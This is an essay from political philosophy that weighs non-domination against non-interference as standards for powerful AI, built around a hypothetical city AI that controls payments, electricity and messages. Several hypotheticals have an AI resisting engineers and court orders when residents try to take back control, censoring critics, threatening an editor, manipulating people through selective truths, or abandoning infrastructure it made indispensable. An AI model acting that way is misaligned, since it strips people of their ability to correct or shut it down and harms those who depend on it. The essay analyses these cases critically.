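# Non-domination and non-interference as standards for powerful AI

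## Two ideas of freedom and the question they raise about powerful AI

Non-interference and non-domination are two standards for judging whether a person is free. Under non-interference, a person is free in a choice as long as no one interferes with it. Under non-domination, a person is free only if no other agent has an unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that agent ever uses it. Political philosophers developed both standards with masters, employers and governments in mind, and some now apply them to artificial intelligence. The standards differ most sharply over an AI that has unchecked power to override people but never uses it, because those people would be free only under non-interference.

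Suppose a city has handed its payments, electricity and messages to a single AI system. The system has never refused a payment, cut the power to a home or held back a message, and it has never threatened to. But nobody could stop it from doing any of these things. The city kept no second payment network and no manual controls for the grid, and the system is capable enough to get around any engineer or court order. The residents shop, organise, argue and criticise the mayor as they please. Are they free, given that the system could interfere whenever it chose?

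### Freedom as non-interference

On the most familiar account of political freedom, the wider the area in which a person can act without obstruction by other people, the freer he is. Berlin (1958), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, called this "negative" freedom and contrasted it with "positive" liberty, the wish to be one's own master. He distrusted what later thinkers had made of that wish, because anyone who claims to know another person's "real" self can coerce him and call the result his freedom.

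On Berlin's account, only other people can take away negative liberty. Someone who cannot jump ten feet in the air is not unfree for that reason, and a man too poor to buy bread is unfree only if other people have arranged things so that he stays poor. A storm that blacked out the city would not make the residents less free. Berlin wrote about interference by human beings, so counting an AI's refusal of a payment as interference stretches his account a little.

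Blocking an option also reduces a person's freedom when they don't want that option. Berlin pictured options as doors, and Pettit explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* why all of them have to be open, including the ones nobody pushes. If only the preferred door mattered, a prisoner could become free by coming to prefer prison. So if the city AI blocked messages critical of itself, it would reduce the freedom even of a resident who had never thought of sending one.

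Berlin saw that liberty of this kind has no necessary connection with self-government, because it depends on how much a government interferes with people, not on who governs them. He thought a "liberal-minded despot" could conceivably leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom, perhaps more than some democracies do. The city AI is an extreme case of such a despot. It interferes with no one, so by Berlin's measure the residents have as much freedom in relation to it as anyone could have.

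### Freedom as non-domination

Roman lawyers instead defined freedom by contrast with slavery. In an interview with 3:16 AM, the historian Quentin Skinner pointed to the opening of the Digest, a compilation of Roman law, which divides people into the free and the enslaved. A free person is *sui iuris*, able to act in their own right, while a slave is *in potestate*, in the power of a master, however the master treats them.

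In *Liberty as Independence*, Skinner argues that English-speaking writers broadly shared this view until the last decades of the eighteenth century, when a different one replaced it. In an interview with Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, the philosopher Philip Pettit credits Jeremy Bentham with first clearly stating the newer view, that being free simply means being without restraint or constraint. Pettit illustrates the older view with the American colonies in the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax the colonists hated, but declared at the same time that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. Although the colonists no longer had to pay the tax, they still objected to Parliament's claim.

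*Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome* disputes Skinner's account of the Roman material. It points out that for the Romans *arbitrium*, the root of "arbitrary", meant a rational choice within the bounds of virtue and prevailing norms, which differs from the early modern idea of a master's whim. The dispute is about the modern theory's historical origins, and the theory can hold even if part of that history is wrong.

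Skinner's histories and Pettit's philosophy revived the older view, now usually called republicanism (unrelated to the US party). Its standard example is the slave with a kind master. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the law lets the master treat his slaves more or less as he likes, but he mostly leaves them alone. A believer in non-interference has to say that these slaves have some freedom, and more than the slaves of a cruel master. Republicans agree that they are better off but deny that they are freer, because everything they do still depends on the master's permission.

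In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) gives a more familiar example than Roman slavery. An employer has the power to fire a worker for speaking out, for or against the government. At election time the employer lets the worker say whatever she likes, and she speaks without being punished. Pettit holds that she has latitude of speech but not liberty of speech, because whether she can speak ultimately depends on the employer's will.

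Pettit (1997) had given the idea its standard definition in his book *Republicanism*, and Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, takes it as her starting point. One agent dominates another to the extent that three things hold:

1. The first agent has the capacity to interfere with the second.
2. It can use that capacity on an arbitrary basis.
3. The capacity reaches certain choices that are open to the second agent.

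The capacity is the ability to remove, replace or misrepresent someone's options, or to credibly threaten to do so. As Gädeke explains, Pettit requires it to be more or less ready for use. A villain who left his gun at home has only the potential to dominate the people he meets in the park. The holder must also be aware of the capacity, so a visitor who does not know there is a gun in his bag dominates nobody. The city AI can cut off a household with a single instruction, and the example assumes that the AI can register this fact and act on it. Whether any machine can do so in the sense Pettit's theory requires is a separate dispute.

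"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not necessarily unjust or capricious. The city AI may have excellent reasons for everything it does, but its power is still arbitrary because no resident can hold it to those reasons. The phrase "to the extent that" allows for degrees of domination. An employer's power over a worker, for example, is much narrower than a master's over a slave.

Gädeke thinks the definition is too broad. Read literally, it seems to imply that an armed mugger dominates everyone he has noticed in the park. She would reserve the word "domination" for capacities that social norms and practices create and sustain, as the law of slavery sustained the master's. The city AI plausibly counts even on her narrower account, because it owes its position to the city's own arrangements, which residents cannot leave the way they can leave a park.

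Republican freedom requires the absence of a master. It is still distinct from Berlin's positive liberty, because a person can have it without self-mastery and without taking part in politics for its own sake.

### Basic liberties and the eyeball test

The definition covers only "certain choices", so the theory does not treat every petty power as a serious problem. Pettit concentrates on the basic liberties, the choices that a society must secure equally for everyone if its members are to count as free persons. Typical examples are speech, association, movement, changing jobs and managing one's own affairs. Everyone must be able to exercise these liberties at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever one wants. Pettit adds in his handbook chapter that they must also remain worthwhile when everyone exercises them. This rules out a liberty to address a meeting at any moment,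 because nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else spoke too.

The list changes with technology and culture. A Roman citizen did not need an electronic payment account, but a resident of the invented city needs one to pay rent, join a club that charges a fee or give money to a candidate. Residents whose messages do not arrive can organise very little. Control of three utilities therefore amounts to control over most of the basic liberties.

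A milder version of this worry already applies to human institutions. In Mounk and Pettit, the political scientist Yascha Mounk argued that banks, airlines and payment processors should not be allowed to drop customers for their political views. He thought the number of people cut off might be small, but he worried more about the many others who hold back because they cannot tell what would get them dropped. Pettit agreed that such protections were vital. A legislature can impose them on a bank, but nobody in the city can impose them on the AI.

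Pettit uses the eyeball test to judge how much protection is enough. People are adequately protected when they can look others in the eye without the others' power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. Because the test concerns reasons for fear rather than fear itself, a timid person who fears neighbours with no power over her is still free, and a defiant slave who fears nothing is not. Pettit does not require complete insulation from others' power. Social norms or the prospect of being shunned may plainly be enough to stop a rich neighbour from bullying others, in which case legal restraint is unnecessary.

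The test applies to the city AI even though the AI has no eyes to look into, because the test depends on whether residents have reason to fear or defer. Residents may pass it easily in their dealings with one another, since none of them controls the grid, but all of them fail it in relation to the AI, even if they feel no fear or need to defer. On Pettit's account, a person is less than fully free while another agent has power over her basic liberties, even if she learns of that power only afterwards. The same would be true of residents who had always thought the AI was an ordinary billing service.

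### Where the two standards disagree

What each standard implies for a choice depends on whether anyone interferes with it and whether the person affected controls the power to interfere. That makes four combinations, two of which still need examples.

Interference by an uncontrolled power is plainly oppression, and software already interferes with people in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry describes warehouse and delivery workers managed by algorithms. The software sets their workloads and cuts the paid hours of those who fall short, or dismisses them. The workers usually have no way to contest these decisions.

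Interference that the person herself controls sounds odder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy borrows an example from Pettit in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on twenty-four hours' notice, even if she pleads for them sooner. When Bob refuses her tonight, he takes away an option she now wants, but he does so on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement with a day's notice. An AI assistant could do the same by holding back its user's late-night purchases because she told it to, and dropping the rule a day after she cancels it.

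| | Uncontrolled power | Power under the control of those it affects |
|---|---|---|
| No interference | Human: the kind master, or the employer who could fire a worker for speaking out. AI: the city AI. Free by non-interference, unfree by non-domination. | Human: an employer who can dismiss only for cause, through a procedure workers can contest, and who dismisses no one. AI: a payment system that residents can overrule or shut down and that has blocked no one. Free by both standards. |
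| Interference | Human: the master who whips his slaves. AI: the algorithmic manager that cuts workers' hours with no appeal. Unfree by both standards. | Human: Bob, keeping Andrea's keys. AI: the assistant that holds back purchases on its user's orders. Unfree by non-interference, free by non-domination. |

The standards disagree in exactly two cases: when someone has uncontrolled power over a person but doesn't use it, and when someone interferes with a person but under that person's control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of a colony that moves from the first case to the second. A distant imperial power could govern the colony however it liked but hardly bothers to. The colonists revolt, win, and set up their own government, which passes more laws than the empire did. They are now less free by the standard of non-interference but freer by the standard of non-domination,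 provided the new government really answers to them.

The disagreement over self-controlled interference is the less certain of the two. Pettit holds that no acceptable theory of freedom should count something as a hindrance if it is subject to the agent's own will, and he thinks Berlin's theory respects this. If a defender of non-interference agrees, Bob's refusal no longer counts as interference, and the two views agree about the cupboard. The disagreement over law is harder to settle. A citizen has only a share of control over the law and is bound by it even when she votes against it, and Bentham thought that every law took away some liberty. Republicans reply that a law the citizens control on equal terms does not dominate them. They can still concede that interference matters for its own sake, since few people would want to live under rules for every detail of life, however well they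 controlled those rules.

The choice of standard has practical consequences for AI in both cells. Suppose a city replaced its AI system with one that residents could overrule, then voted to have it enforce speed limits and freeze fraudsters' accounts. Interference would increase. Under non-interference that would be a loss of freedom, offset by any interference from other people that the new rules prevented, while under non-domination the change would be a gain. The philosopher Robert Sparrow places a friendly superintelligence in the cell with unused power. He argues that an AI that greatly exceeded human performance in virtually all domains would be a master even if it were friendly.

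Goldwater rejects the republican reading of both cases. In his view, the supposedly unmolested slave does suffer interference, and the citizen under good regulations accepts some interference in exchange for protection from more, so non-interference alone can handle every case. The argument has some force against the slave example, because laws restrain a slave even while his master is in a good mood. It is weaker against the city example, because the AI has issued no rules or threats. A defender of non-interference who wants to call the residents unfree has to show where the interference is.

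## What a rule of non-interference asks of an AI

A developer could turn the standard of non-interference into an instruction never to interfere with any option open to a person unless that person has authorised the interference. The instruction covers options people don't want as well as those they do, and it applies even when the AI has good motives. An AI that blocks a foolish purchase without permission breaks the instruction, even if it does so for the buyer's own sake. How strict the instruction is depends on what counts as interference.

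### Four kinds of interference

Pettit lists four ways another agent can interfere with a choice, and he thinks Berlin's view broadly supports the list. The city AI, which runs payments, electricity and messages, could interfere in all four ways.

The AI can remove an option by force, but also by controlling an agenda. It could refuse every payment to a tenants' union, or draw up the council's shortlist of sites for a new school and leave out one that the council might have chosen.

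Replacing an option means attaching a penalty to it. Pettit calls the penalised version of an option X "X-minus" and treats it as a different option. If the AI adds a ten per cent charge to donations for one candidate, residents can still donate to that candidate, but only with the charge. The difference has to matter to the person choosing, or at least be one that people conventionally care about, so an AI does not replace an option by sending a letter to the newspaper over a different cable.

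An agent misrepresents an option by deceiving someone about it or manipulating how they perceive or understand it. An AI might tell a protest organiser that the main square is booked when it is free. It might also show patients only the worst reviews of a clinic, which would mislead them without stating anything false.

The last kind of interference is a credible threat to do any of these things, such as a warning to an editor that the presses will lose power if a story runs. If the editor drops the story, the AI has interfered even though the power stays on and the records show no outage.

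Rewards differ from penalties as long as people can refuse them. Cheap electricity at night leaves the old options in place and adds a new one, "X-plus", which is doing X and taking the reward. By Pettit's reasoning, a reward that nobody can refuse reduces freedom as a penalty does, however welcome it is. For example, if the AI publicly thanked everyone who came to the mayor's rally, people could no longer attend quietly.

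### Disputes over the list

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer accept only the first item, holding that other people reduce someone's freedom only by preventing actions. They can still explain why threats matter, because a threat removes a combination of actions. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, illustrates this with someone who is free to go to the park today and free to go to the beach today, but not free to do both, because they are too far apart. Similarly, a mugger's victim can keep his wallet but cannot keep it and also avoid being stabbed. The editor can no longer both print the story and keep the power on.

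Garnett describes two cases that this reasoning does not cover, which suggests that the dispute is about more than labels. In the first, A implants a chip in B's heart that can kill B at the press of a button, and uses it to make B obey. After five years the chip breaks without anyone noticing, and B goes on obeying for five more. During those last five years nothing prevents B from defying A and surviving, so a prevention-only view implies that B became free when the chip broke, even though B still obeys the same orders out of the same fear.

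In the second case the chip is in B's brain, and A uses it to change what B wants. A might turn a 99 per cent chance that B picks one option into a 99 per cent chance that B picks another. B's options stay the same. Carter and Kramer both hold that brainwashing can reduce freedom, but Garnett argues that their theory doesn't support this claim, because on that theory wanting one thing never prevents a person from doing another. He concludes that freedom requires the absence of both coercion and prevention.

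Both cases matter more for AI than the chips example suggests. A system that deals with people mainly through language can threaten a power cut it could not carry out, and it can change what people want without removing any of their options. A rule that counts only prevention as interference would allow both, which is a good reason for a designer to prefer Pettit's longer list. But using the longer list requires distinguishing manipulation from persuasion. Garnett sees no loss of freedom when someone changes another person's mind with new information and good reasons. That settles the easy cases, but not the case of an AI that says only true things and chooses carefully which ones to mention.

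Another dispute is over whether the agent must interfere knowingly. Pettit requires this, but the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs does not. Suppose the AI balances the grid by cutting supply to one district every evening, and the system does not register that the cuts have ended the district's evening meetings. By Pettit's definition this is an obstacle but not interference. Van Parijs would still count it as a loss of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) lists him among those who equate being unfree with being unable, so for him even a storm could make the residents less free.

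The same entry describes two positions in between. On the causal view, a person is unfree whenever someone else's action caused their inability to do something. On the responsibility view, whoever created the obstacle must also be morally responsible for it. The causal view suits an AI better because nobody has to decide what the system knew or whether a machine can be responsible. It is also very demanding, since almost any way of running a grid makes somebody unable to do something.

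### Critch's boundaries

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, have made two proposals that come close to a rule of non-interference. One is to respect the boundary between a living system and its surroundings. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, lists examples such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence around a yard, a computer firewall and a national border. Some social norms protect boundaries. In many cultures, for example, someone who wants to hug his boss has to ask first. Critch thinks that whether AI causes human extinction depends very much on whether certain boundaries hold, including those of the human body and mind.

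He made the idea more exact in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, which divides the world into four parts. For a person, these are roughly her inner states, the actions through which she affects the world, the perceptions through which the world affects her, and everything else. "Infiltration" measures, in bits of information, how much the world affects her inner states and actions without passing through her perceptions. "Exfiltration" measures how much her inner states affect the world without passing through her actions. The boundary is perfect when both are zero, but real boundaries are only approximate.

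This measure only partly overlaps with Pettit's list. Garnett's brain chip is a clear case of infiltration, because it changes what B wants without B perceiving anything. An ordinary lie reaches its victim through the eyes and ears, so it adds no infiltration. A refused payment doesn't touch the resident's body or mind, and counts as a crossing only if her boundary includes her bank account. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* points out that boundaries such as property rights depend on local law and custom, so an AI could not simply detect them.

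Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes two single-celled organisms that open up to exchange DNA, each by its own "decision". The AI safety researcher known as davidad gave the example of a patient who consents to surgery. Without some protocol for consent, he said, an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation. He did not yet know how to work out the mathematics of such protocols. He also agreed that boundaries would not cover everything people mean by safety, and that separate rules might be needed for things like clean air and water.

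### Turner's non-obstruction

The alignment researcher Alex Turner starts from people's goals. Suppose a group has to decide whether to switch on an AI without knowing exactly what its members will want later. Turner takes a whole set of goals they might have, S, and calls the AI non-obstructive for that set if switching it on does not lower how well they can achieve any of them:

$$\forall P \in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI})$$

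Here P is a goal and pol(P) is the plan people would follow if they had that goal. The AI's policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. V is how well people can expect to achieve the goal, given their plan and the AI's policy, starting with the AI either on or off.

Take two goals the city's residents might have, and score from 0 to 10 how well they could expect to achieve each:

| Goal | AI off | Quiet AI on | Censoring AI on |
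|---|---|---|---|
| Keep homes warm all winter | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Vote out the mayor | 6 | 7 | 2 |

The quiet AI passes because its scores, 9 and 7, are at least as high as the scores with no AI, 5 and 6. The censoring AI, which blocks messages critical of the mayor, fails because its second score is 2, which is below 6. Its scores add up to 11, the same total as with no AI, but under Turner's condition warmer homes cannot make up for a lost election campaign. The condition also protects residents who like the mayor, because it covers how they would fare if they changed their minds.

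The calculation varies what people want, and their plans with it, but holds the AI's policy fixed. Suppose the quiet AI could cut off any household and nobody could stop it. If its policy is never to do so, whatever the residents try to achieve, the scores remain 9 and 7 even if its power is unlimited. Turner accepts this result. He imagines an AI that nobody can correct, but that greatly empowers people and then leaves the future to them, and he counts it as non-obstructive. In practice he would still want people to be able to correct an AI, because it is hard to know beforehand that one will turn out so well.

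Republican freedom requires more. In Pettit's formulation, a person must be able to choose as she wishes, regardless of what she or anyone else prefers. Turner's condition covers only her own preferences. To cover the AI's as well, one would have to recalculate the scores for every policy the AI could adopt at will. The quiet AI would then fail, because one of those policies is to cut everyone off.

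Turner's condition still requires more than never having interfered, because a policy includes what the AI would do in situations that have not come up. An AI fails the condition if it would block messages once someone campaigned against the mayor, even if it has blocked none so far because nobody has campaigned. Turner says that even a dictator AI aligned with people's initial values would obstruct most goals. If people later wanted something else, it would still steer towards what they wanted at first.

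The condition also counts side effects, whether or not the AI knows about them, so the evening power cuts would count against the AI. Turner acknowledges that the condition has some odd results. A friendly AI is obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. An AI that kills everyone may be non-obstructive if another AI was about to do the same.

### Advantages of a rule about conduct

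An auditor can check which payments an AI refused, which messages it delayed and which of its statements were false. It is harder to establish everything the AI could do, because it may have abilities that nobody has tested. This makes non-interference easier to check, but only partly, since manipulation may leave little trace in the records and investigators would have to infer from tests what an AI would do in new situations. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* similarly claims that different observers can verify whether a boundary is intact, which should make boundaries easier to agree on than most preferences. More generally, *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) lists popularity and relative technical tractability among the reasons deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and rules, looks attractive as an alignment target.

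A rule about conduct also doesn't require the AI to be weak. An AI that balances a city's grid has to be able to switch supply on and off, so removing that ability would end the service. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes davidad's view that, if powerful AIs with alien minds may arise, the world needs a "night watchman" that can credibly threaten force, although perhaps it should only defend boundaries.

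Such a watchman would break the strict rule, though, because a credible threat is a form of interference. The watchman fits better with a rule to minimize total interference, which allows some interference to prevent more. *Freedom and Actual Interference* defends this reasoning for laws, by analogy with an action that causes some pain but more pleasure overall. The reasoning is riskier when an AI uses it, because the AI could justify almost any interference by its own estimate of what it was preventing. The strict rule prevents this, but an AI that follows it may have to stand by while people interfere with one another.

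An AI that follows a rule of non-interference can still help people. It can make offers that they are free to refuse, give them accurate information and argue with them openly. Under Turner's condition, it can raise the scores for any number of goals, as long as it lowers none. A rule that kept AI out of people's lives altogether would prevent the censorship, but it would also prevent the AI from making homes warmer.

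### The city AI under the rule

The city AI has not blocked or threatened anyone. As long as it has not deceived or manipulated anyone either, it has done nothing on Pettit's list. It also meets Turner's condition for everyday goals, provided its services are at least as good as the ones they replaced and it would leave residents alone whichever of those goals they pursued.

The result is less clear if the set includes the goal of running the city without the AI. Turner sets aside silly goals, such as never switching on any AI, but residents could have good reasons for wanting to control their grid again. The AI could get around any engineer or court order, and the example doesn't specify whether it would. If it would resist, it fails Turner's condition even though it has never had to resist anyone. Even if it would step aside, residents could be worse off than if they had never switched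 it on, because the city kept no manual controls.

The AI could also harm the residents by stopping work. A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* discusses an AI that automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves and then stops maintaining it. People die as a result, even though the AI has in one sense respected everyone's boundaries.

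Philosophers disagree about whether such omissions take away freedom. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, snow has blocked someone's front door, and a neighbour outside could easily clear it but doesn't. Kramer and others say the neighbour has not made the person inside unfree. Others think some omissions do take away freedom, especially when the agent is responsible for them or could easily remove the obstacle. The case against the city AI is stronger than the one against the neighbour, because residents gave up their other ways of getting power when the AI took over the grid. A workable rule would therefore treat a sudden stop as removing an option, at least until people could run the grid themselves.

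Turner's condition can handle this case only with the right point of comparison. Abandoning the grid leaves the residents much worse off than if the AI had never been switched on, but almost no worse off than if it were switched off today, which would black out the city. Turner suggests measuring over a limited period, such as a year, but a city may take longer than that to lose its engineers and scrap its spare equipment.

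Suppose the city AI meets even these stricter terms with a policy of keeping the grid running, deceiving nobody, and restoring the manual controls and stepping aside if the residents ask. The residents could then pursue any goal in the set at least as well as before. But the inequality treats that policy as fixed, and in this city only the AI decides whether to keep it.

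## Why a power that is never used might still take away freedom

An AI that leaves people alone only because it chooses to could choose to interfere. Pettit thinks people who depend on such a choice are already less free, even if the AI never interferes. His main argument starts from a point Berlin accepted, that a prisoner does not become free by ceasing to want to leave, and extends it to a prisoner who wins over his jailer. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a version of non-interference, agree about the contented prisoner but reject Pettit's conclusion.

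### The prisoner and the jailer

In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a hindrance takes away freedom only when it stops someone from doing "what he has a will to". On that view, locking a door doesn't reduce the freedom of a person who doesn't want to go through it. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison life, and Pettit regards this objection as devastating. To avoid that result, a theory has to require every option in a choice to be open, whatever the person prefers.

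Pettit then adds a doorkeeper to Berlin's picture of freedom as open doors. The doorkeeper can shut any door whenever he likes, so a visitor walks through one only because the doorkeeper lets him. Pettit calls this power "standby" control. To show that it matters for freedom, he supposes that the doorkeeper is hostile and means to shut one door. If open doors were enough for freedom, the visitor could make himself free by flattering the doorkeeper until he relented. Pettit finds it absurd that anyone could become free by flattering the person who has power over him.

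Applied to the prison, the whole argument has four steps:

1. Learning to like a locked cell does not make a prisoner free, so every option must be open whatever he himself prefers.
2. Flattering the jailer does not make him free either, even if the jailer then leaves the cell unlocked.
3. Goodwill that comes by luck gives a prisoner no more freedom than goodwill he has won by flattery.
4. So every option must also be open whatever the jailer prefers, which is impossible while the jailer can close it at will.

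The claim about flattery does not follow from the claim about contentment. A prisoner who becomes content with his cell still cannot open the door, while one who flatters his jailer into unlocking it can. Berlin could therefore say that the flatterer has gained some freedom and the contented prisoner none.

The argument from flattery rests on a judgement about a case. Many people share that judgement, but someone can accept the argument about contentment without sharing it. A principle broad enough to cover both cases, that nobody becomes free by accommodating himself to whatever confines him, would also cover too much. A prisoner who persuades a parole board to release him for good has won over people with power over him, and he is free when he walks out. His case differs from the flatterer's because the board has given up its power and the jailer has not. The principle would therefore have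 to apply only where the power remains, and whether a remaining power matters is what the two sides dispute.

Pettit also argues that a good theory should make freedom demanding enough to seriously constrain institutions, and non-domination demands more than non-interference. This supports his view only up to a point, because an ideal that nobody could meet would demand even more, and several critics think non-domination is such an ideal.

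### Freedom weighted by probability

Carter and Kramer can agree that something is wrong with the flatterer's position without accepting Pettit's explanation. Kramer (2010), in *Freedom and the Rule of Law*, measures a person's overall freedom by the combinations of actions she can perform together or one after another. The flatterer can leave his cell or insult the jailer, but he cannot insult the jailer and then leave. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, say the same of anyone who avoids trouble by flattering her superior or by doing nothing he would dislike. They borrow Joel Feinberg's comparison of a person's liberties to railway lines, in which some choices lead to a main line with many further branches and others lead to a siding.

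Kramer's full measure is a complicated fraction that includes both the combinations open to a person and those that other people have closed. He leaves out whatever nature alone makes impossible. If he counted such inabilities as unfreedoms, he would have to count being unable to fly around the galaxy once, twice, three times and so on. The denominator would then be infinite, and nobody's freedom could be measured.

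Carter and Kramer then weight each option by how likely it is to stay open. In its simplest form, for single options, the calculation is

$$\text{expected open options} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that someone would stop the person from taking option $i$ if she tried. The words "if she tried" matter. Republicans have sometimes accused their opponents of looking only at interference that actually happens, and Carter and Shnayderman answer that the measure has always covered interference that would happen if the person acted differently.

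It also covers most kind masters. A master in a good mood today may be in a bad one tomorrow, so his slave is more likely to suffer interference than a free person is. Carter and Shnayderman accept that a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else, but only if three things were all extremely unlikely:

- that the master would ever interfere, whatever the slave chose to do
- that the master would sell the slave or give him away
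- that the master would die without having arranged for the slave's release

They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". If it did occur, they see no reason to call the slave unfree or his life precarious.

Kramer gives the example of a recluse who is strong enough to exploit everyone around him but is firmly unwilling to. His strength could be physical, or it could lie in a talent or family name that would bring him loyal followers if he wanted them. Because he keeps to himself, nobody has to adjust to his wishes, and Kramer concludes that his power hardly reduces anyone's freedom. He thinks it distorts the situation to say, as republicans must, that the recluse has severely curtailed his neighbours' freedom. According to Goldwater, the underlying disagreement is about how domination relates to unfreedom. Pettit holds that they are connected by definition, while for Carter and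 Kramer, whether domination makes people unfree is an empirical question about how likely interference is.

The city AI is restrained like the recluse, but the residents cannot ignore it as villagers can ignore a man on a hill, because they need it to pay the rent. It is also unclear whether an AI would meet the three conditions more easily than a human master. Software has no bad moods, and a fixed program may behave more steadily than any person. But its owner could sell it, a thief could copy and alter it, and the city might install a new version every few months, each time giving the residents a new master whose restraint they had not yet seen.

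### 99.9 options against 95

Suppose an AI can block any of 100 things a resident might do this year, such as sending a message or hiring a hall. If she tries any one of them, there is a 0.1 per cent chance that the AI will block it, and she cannot appeal. In a neighbouring city, a public agency has the same power over the same 100 activities. It blocks five of them, but residents can appeal to a body that can overturn any of its decisions.

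| | The AI | The agency |
|---|---|---|
| Options open, on average | 99.9 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Pairs of options open, on average | about 4,940 of 4,950 | 4,465 of 4,950 |
| Options the power-holder could close without appeal | 100 | 0 |

By the probability measure, people are freer under the AI than under the agency, and would remain so until the chance of a block reached 5 per cent. Counting pairs, which is closer to what Carter and Kramer propose, widens the gap. A republican would prefer the agency because of the bottom row, which shows that under the AI a resident does all 100 things by permission.

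Pettit thinks two people can be equally free persons with different numbers of options, as long as both have adequate and equal protection in their basic liberties, so he would not settle the comparison by counting options. On this view, if the agency's five prohibitions apply to everyone and leave the basic liberties intact, they don't lower anyone's status.

The figure of 99.9 doesn't show how long the risk lasts or whether the blocks would come separately or together. If the AI's blocks are permanent and the same risk recurs every year, the average number of open options falls below 95 after 52 years. The table also assumes that the AI blocks each option independently. If there were instead a 0.1 per cent chance that it blocks all 100 at once, the average would still be 99.9, and the average number of open pairs would rise slightly, to about 4,945. By this measure, then, a small risk of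 losing every option at once is no worse than small, independent risks of losing each one. People who worry about powerful AI usually have sudden, total loss in mind, which an average represents poorly. Carter and Kramer could answer that such a risk is terrible for reasons other than its effect on how free people are today.

The two sides also use probability differently. Write $h$ for the chance that a power-holder comes to want to interfere, and $q$ for the chance that some protection stops it if it does. Then

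$$P(\text{interference}) = h\,(1-q)$$

The AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of wanting to interfere ($h$) and no chance of being stopped if it does ($q$), so the chance of interference is 0.1 per cent. An official who wants to block one application in ten, but whom the appeal body stops 99 times out of 100, also has a 0.1 per cent chance of interfering. On the probability measure the AI and the official reduce freedom equally, but a republican cares about $q$ and so prefers the official. *Preserving Republican Freedom* accepts that no protection can rule out interference altogether, but asks for protections that make non-interference as probable as possible in each scenario in which someone has the power to interfere. By this standard, people need strong protection in case the AI turns hostile, even if it probably never will.

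Some republicans give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, defines unfreedom as subjection to a *risk* of arbitrary interference. She has in mind members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. She argues that whether they are free can sometimes depend on what it is reasonable to believe about that risk.

Differences in likelihood are a real difficulty for the view that only the possibility of interference matters. Carter and Shnayderman discuss the Patriot Act, which gave the US government wide powers of surveillance and detention after the attacks of September 2001. They compare its effect on Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a young Muslim from Pakistan studying nuclear physics in the United States. The government could in principle use its powers against either of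 them, but it is much more likely to use them against Musa. On that view, the law takes the same freedom from both.

Pettit can partly avoid this result because he treats domination as a matter of degree. It varies with how hard or dangerous interference would be for the power-holder, and with how "psychologically congenial" the power-holder finds it. That last point brings him closer to Carter and Kramer than his talk of masters suggests. If a master who could hardly bear to interfere has less power for that reason, the AI's character affects how much it dominates the residents, and a sufficiently reluctant AI would dominate them only slightly. Sparrow's argument about friendly superintelligence raises the further question of whether an AI that could not want to interfere at all would dominate anyone.

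### Kolodny's charge of possibilism

If an unused power is enough for domination, everyone may seem to dominate everyone else, since a person's neighbours could easily overpower him if they joined forces. The philosopher Niko Kolodny makes this objection in *The Pecking Order* (2023), where he calls the republican position "possibilism". Icardi (2025) explains the charge in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*. For a republican, she writes, someone is dominated if another agent *can* interfere with them, even if that agent will not and the person knows it.

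Kolodny combines possibilism with what he calls "will universality", the view that any kind of agent, including a group, can dominate. A city of 100,000 people contains about 167 trillion possible groups of three, and any of them might form a common will and act against a given resident. If that possibility amounts to domination, no law or institution could end it, and it makes little sense to complain of something nobody could avoid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

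Carter and Shnayderman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that however well a republic protects its citizens, some person or group might one day acquire the means to take over the state, and with it unchecked power over everyone. They argue this most forcefully against the philosophers Christian List and Laura Valentini, who drop Pettit's condition that the power must be arbitrary. Without that condition, Carter and Shnayderman argue, a man named Mark is as unfree as a slave, because his wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Pettit can reply that Mark's wife does not dominate him because the law would not let her stab him with impunity, but this reply does not work for people who have taken control of the law itself.

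### Pettit's answer

Pettit replies that Kolodny has confused two kinds of possibility. In a "possible-for" case, an existing agent can already interfere if it wants to. In a "possible-that" case, such an agent might come into being, or an existing agent might gain the resources it now lacks. Pettit counts only the first as domination, because it is part of a person's actual situation, while the second may never arise.

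So not all of the 167 trillion possible groups dominate someone, because a group's members must also know that they can count on one another. Pettit imagines a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others will back him up when he mocks her or tells her to get out. If they are all just as hostile but none realises that the others are, they do not yet dominate her. The political theorist Frank Lovett similarly distinguishes "latent" teams from merely possible ones. The diners in an expensive restaurant are a latent team against a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet, because each can expect the others and the staff to help throw him out. Students who dislike their professor are usually only a possible team, since none can expect the rest to join in if one charges the lectern.

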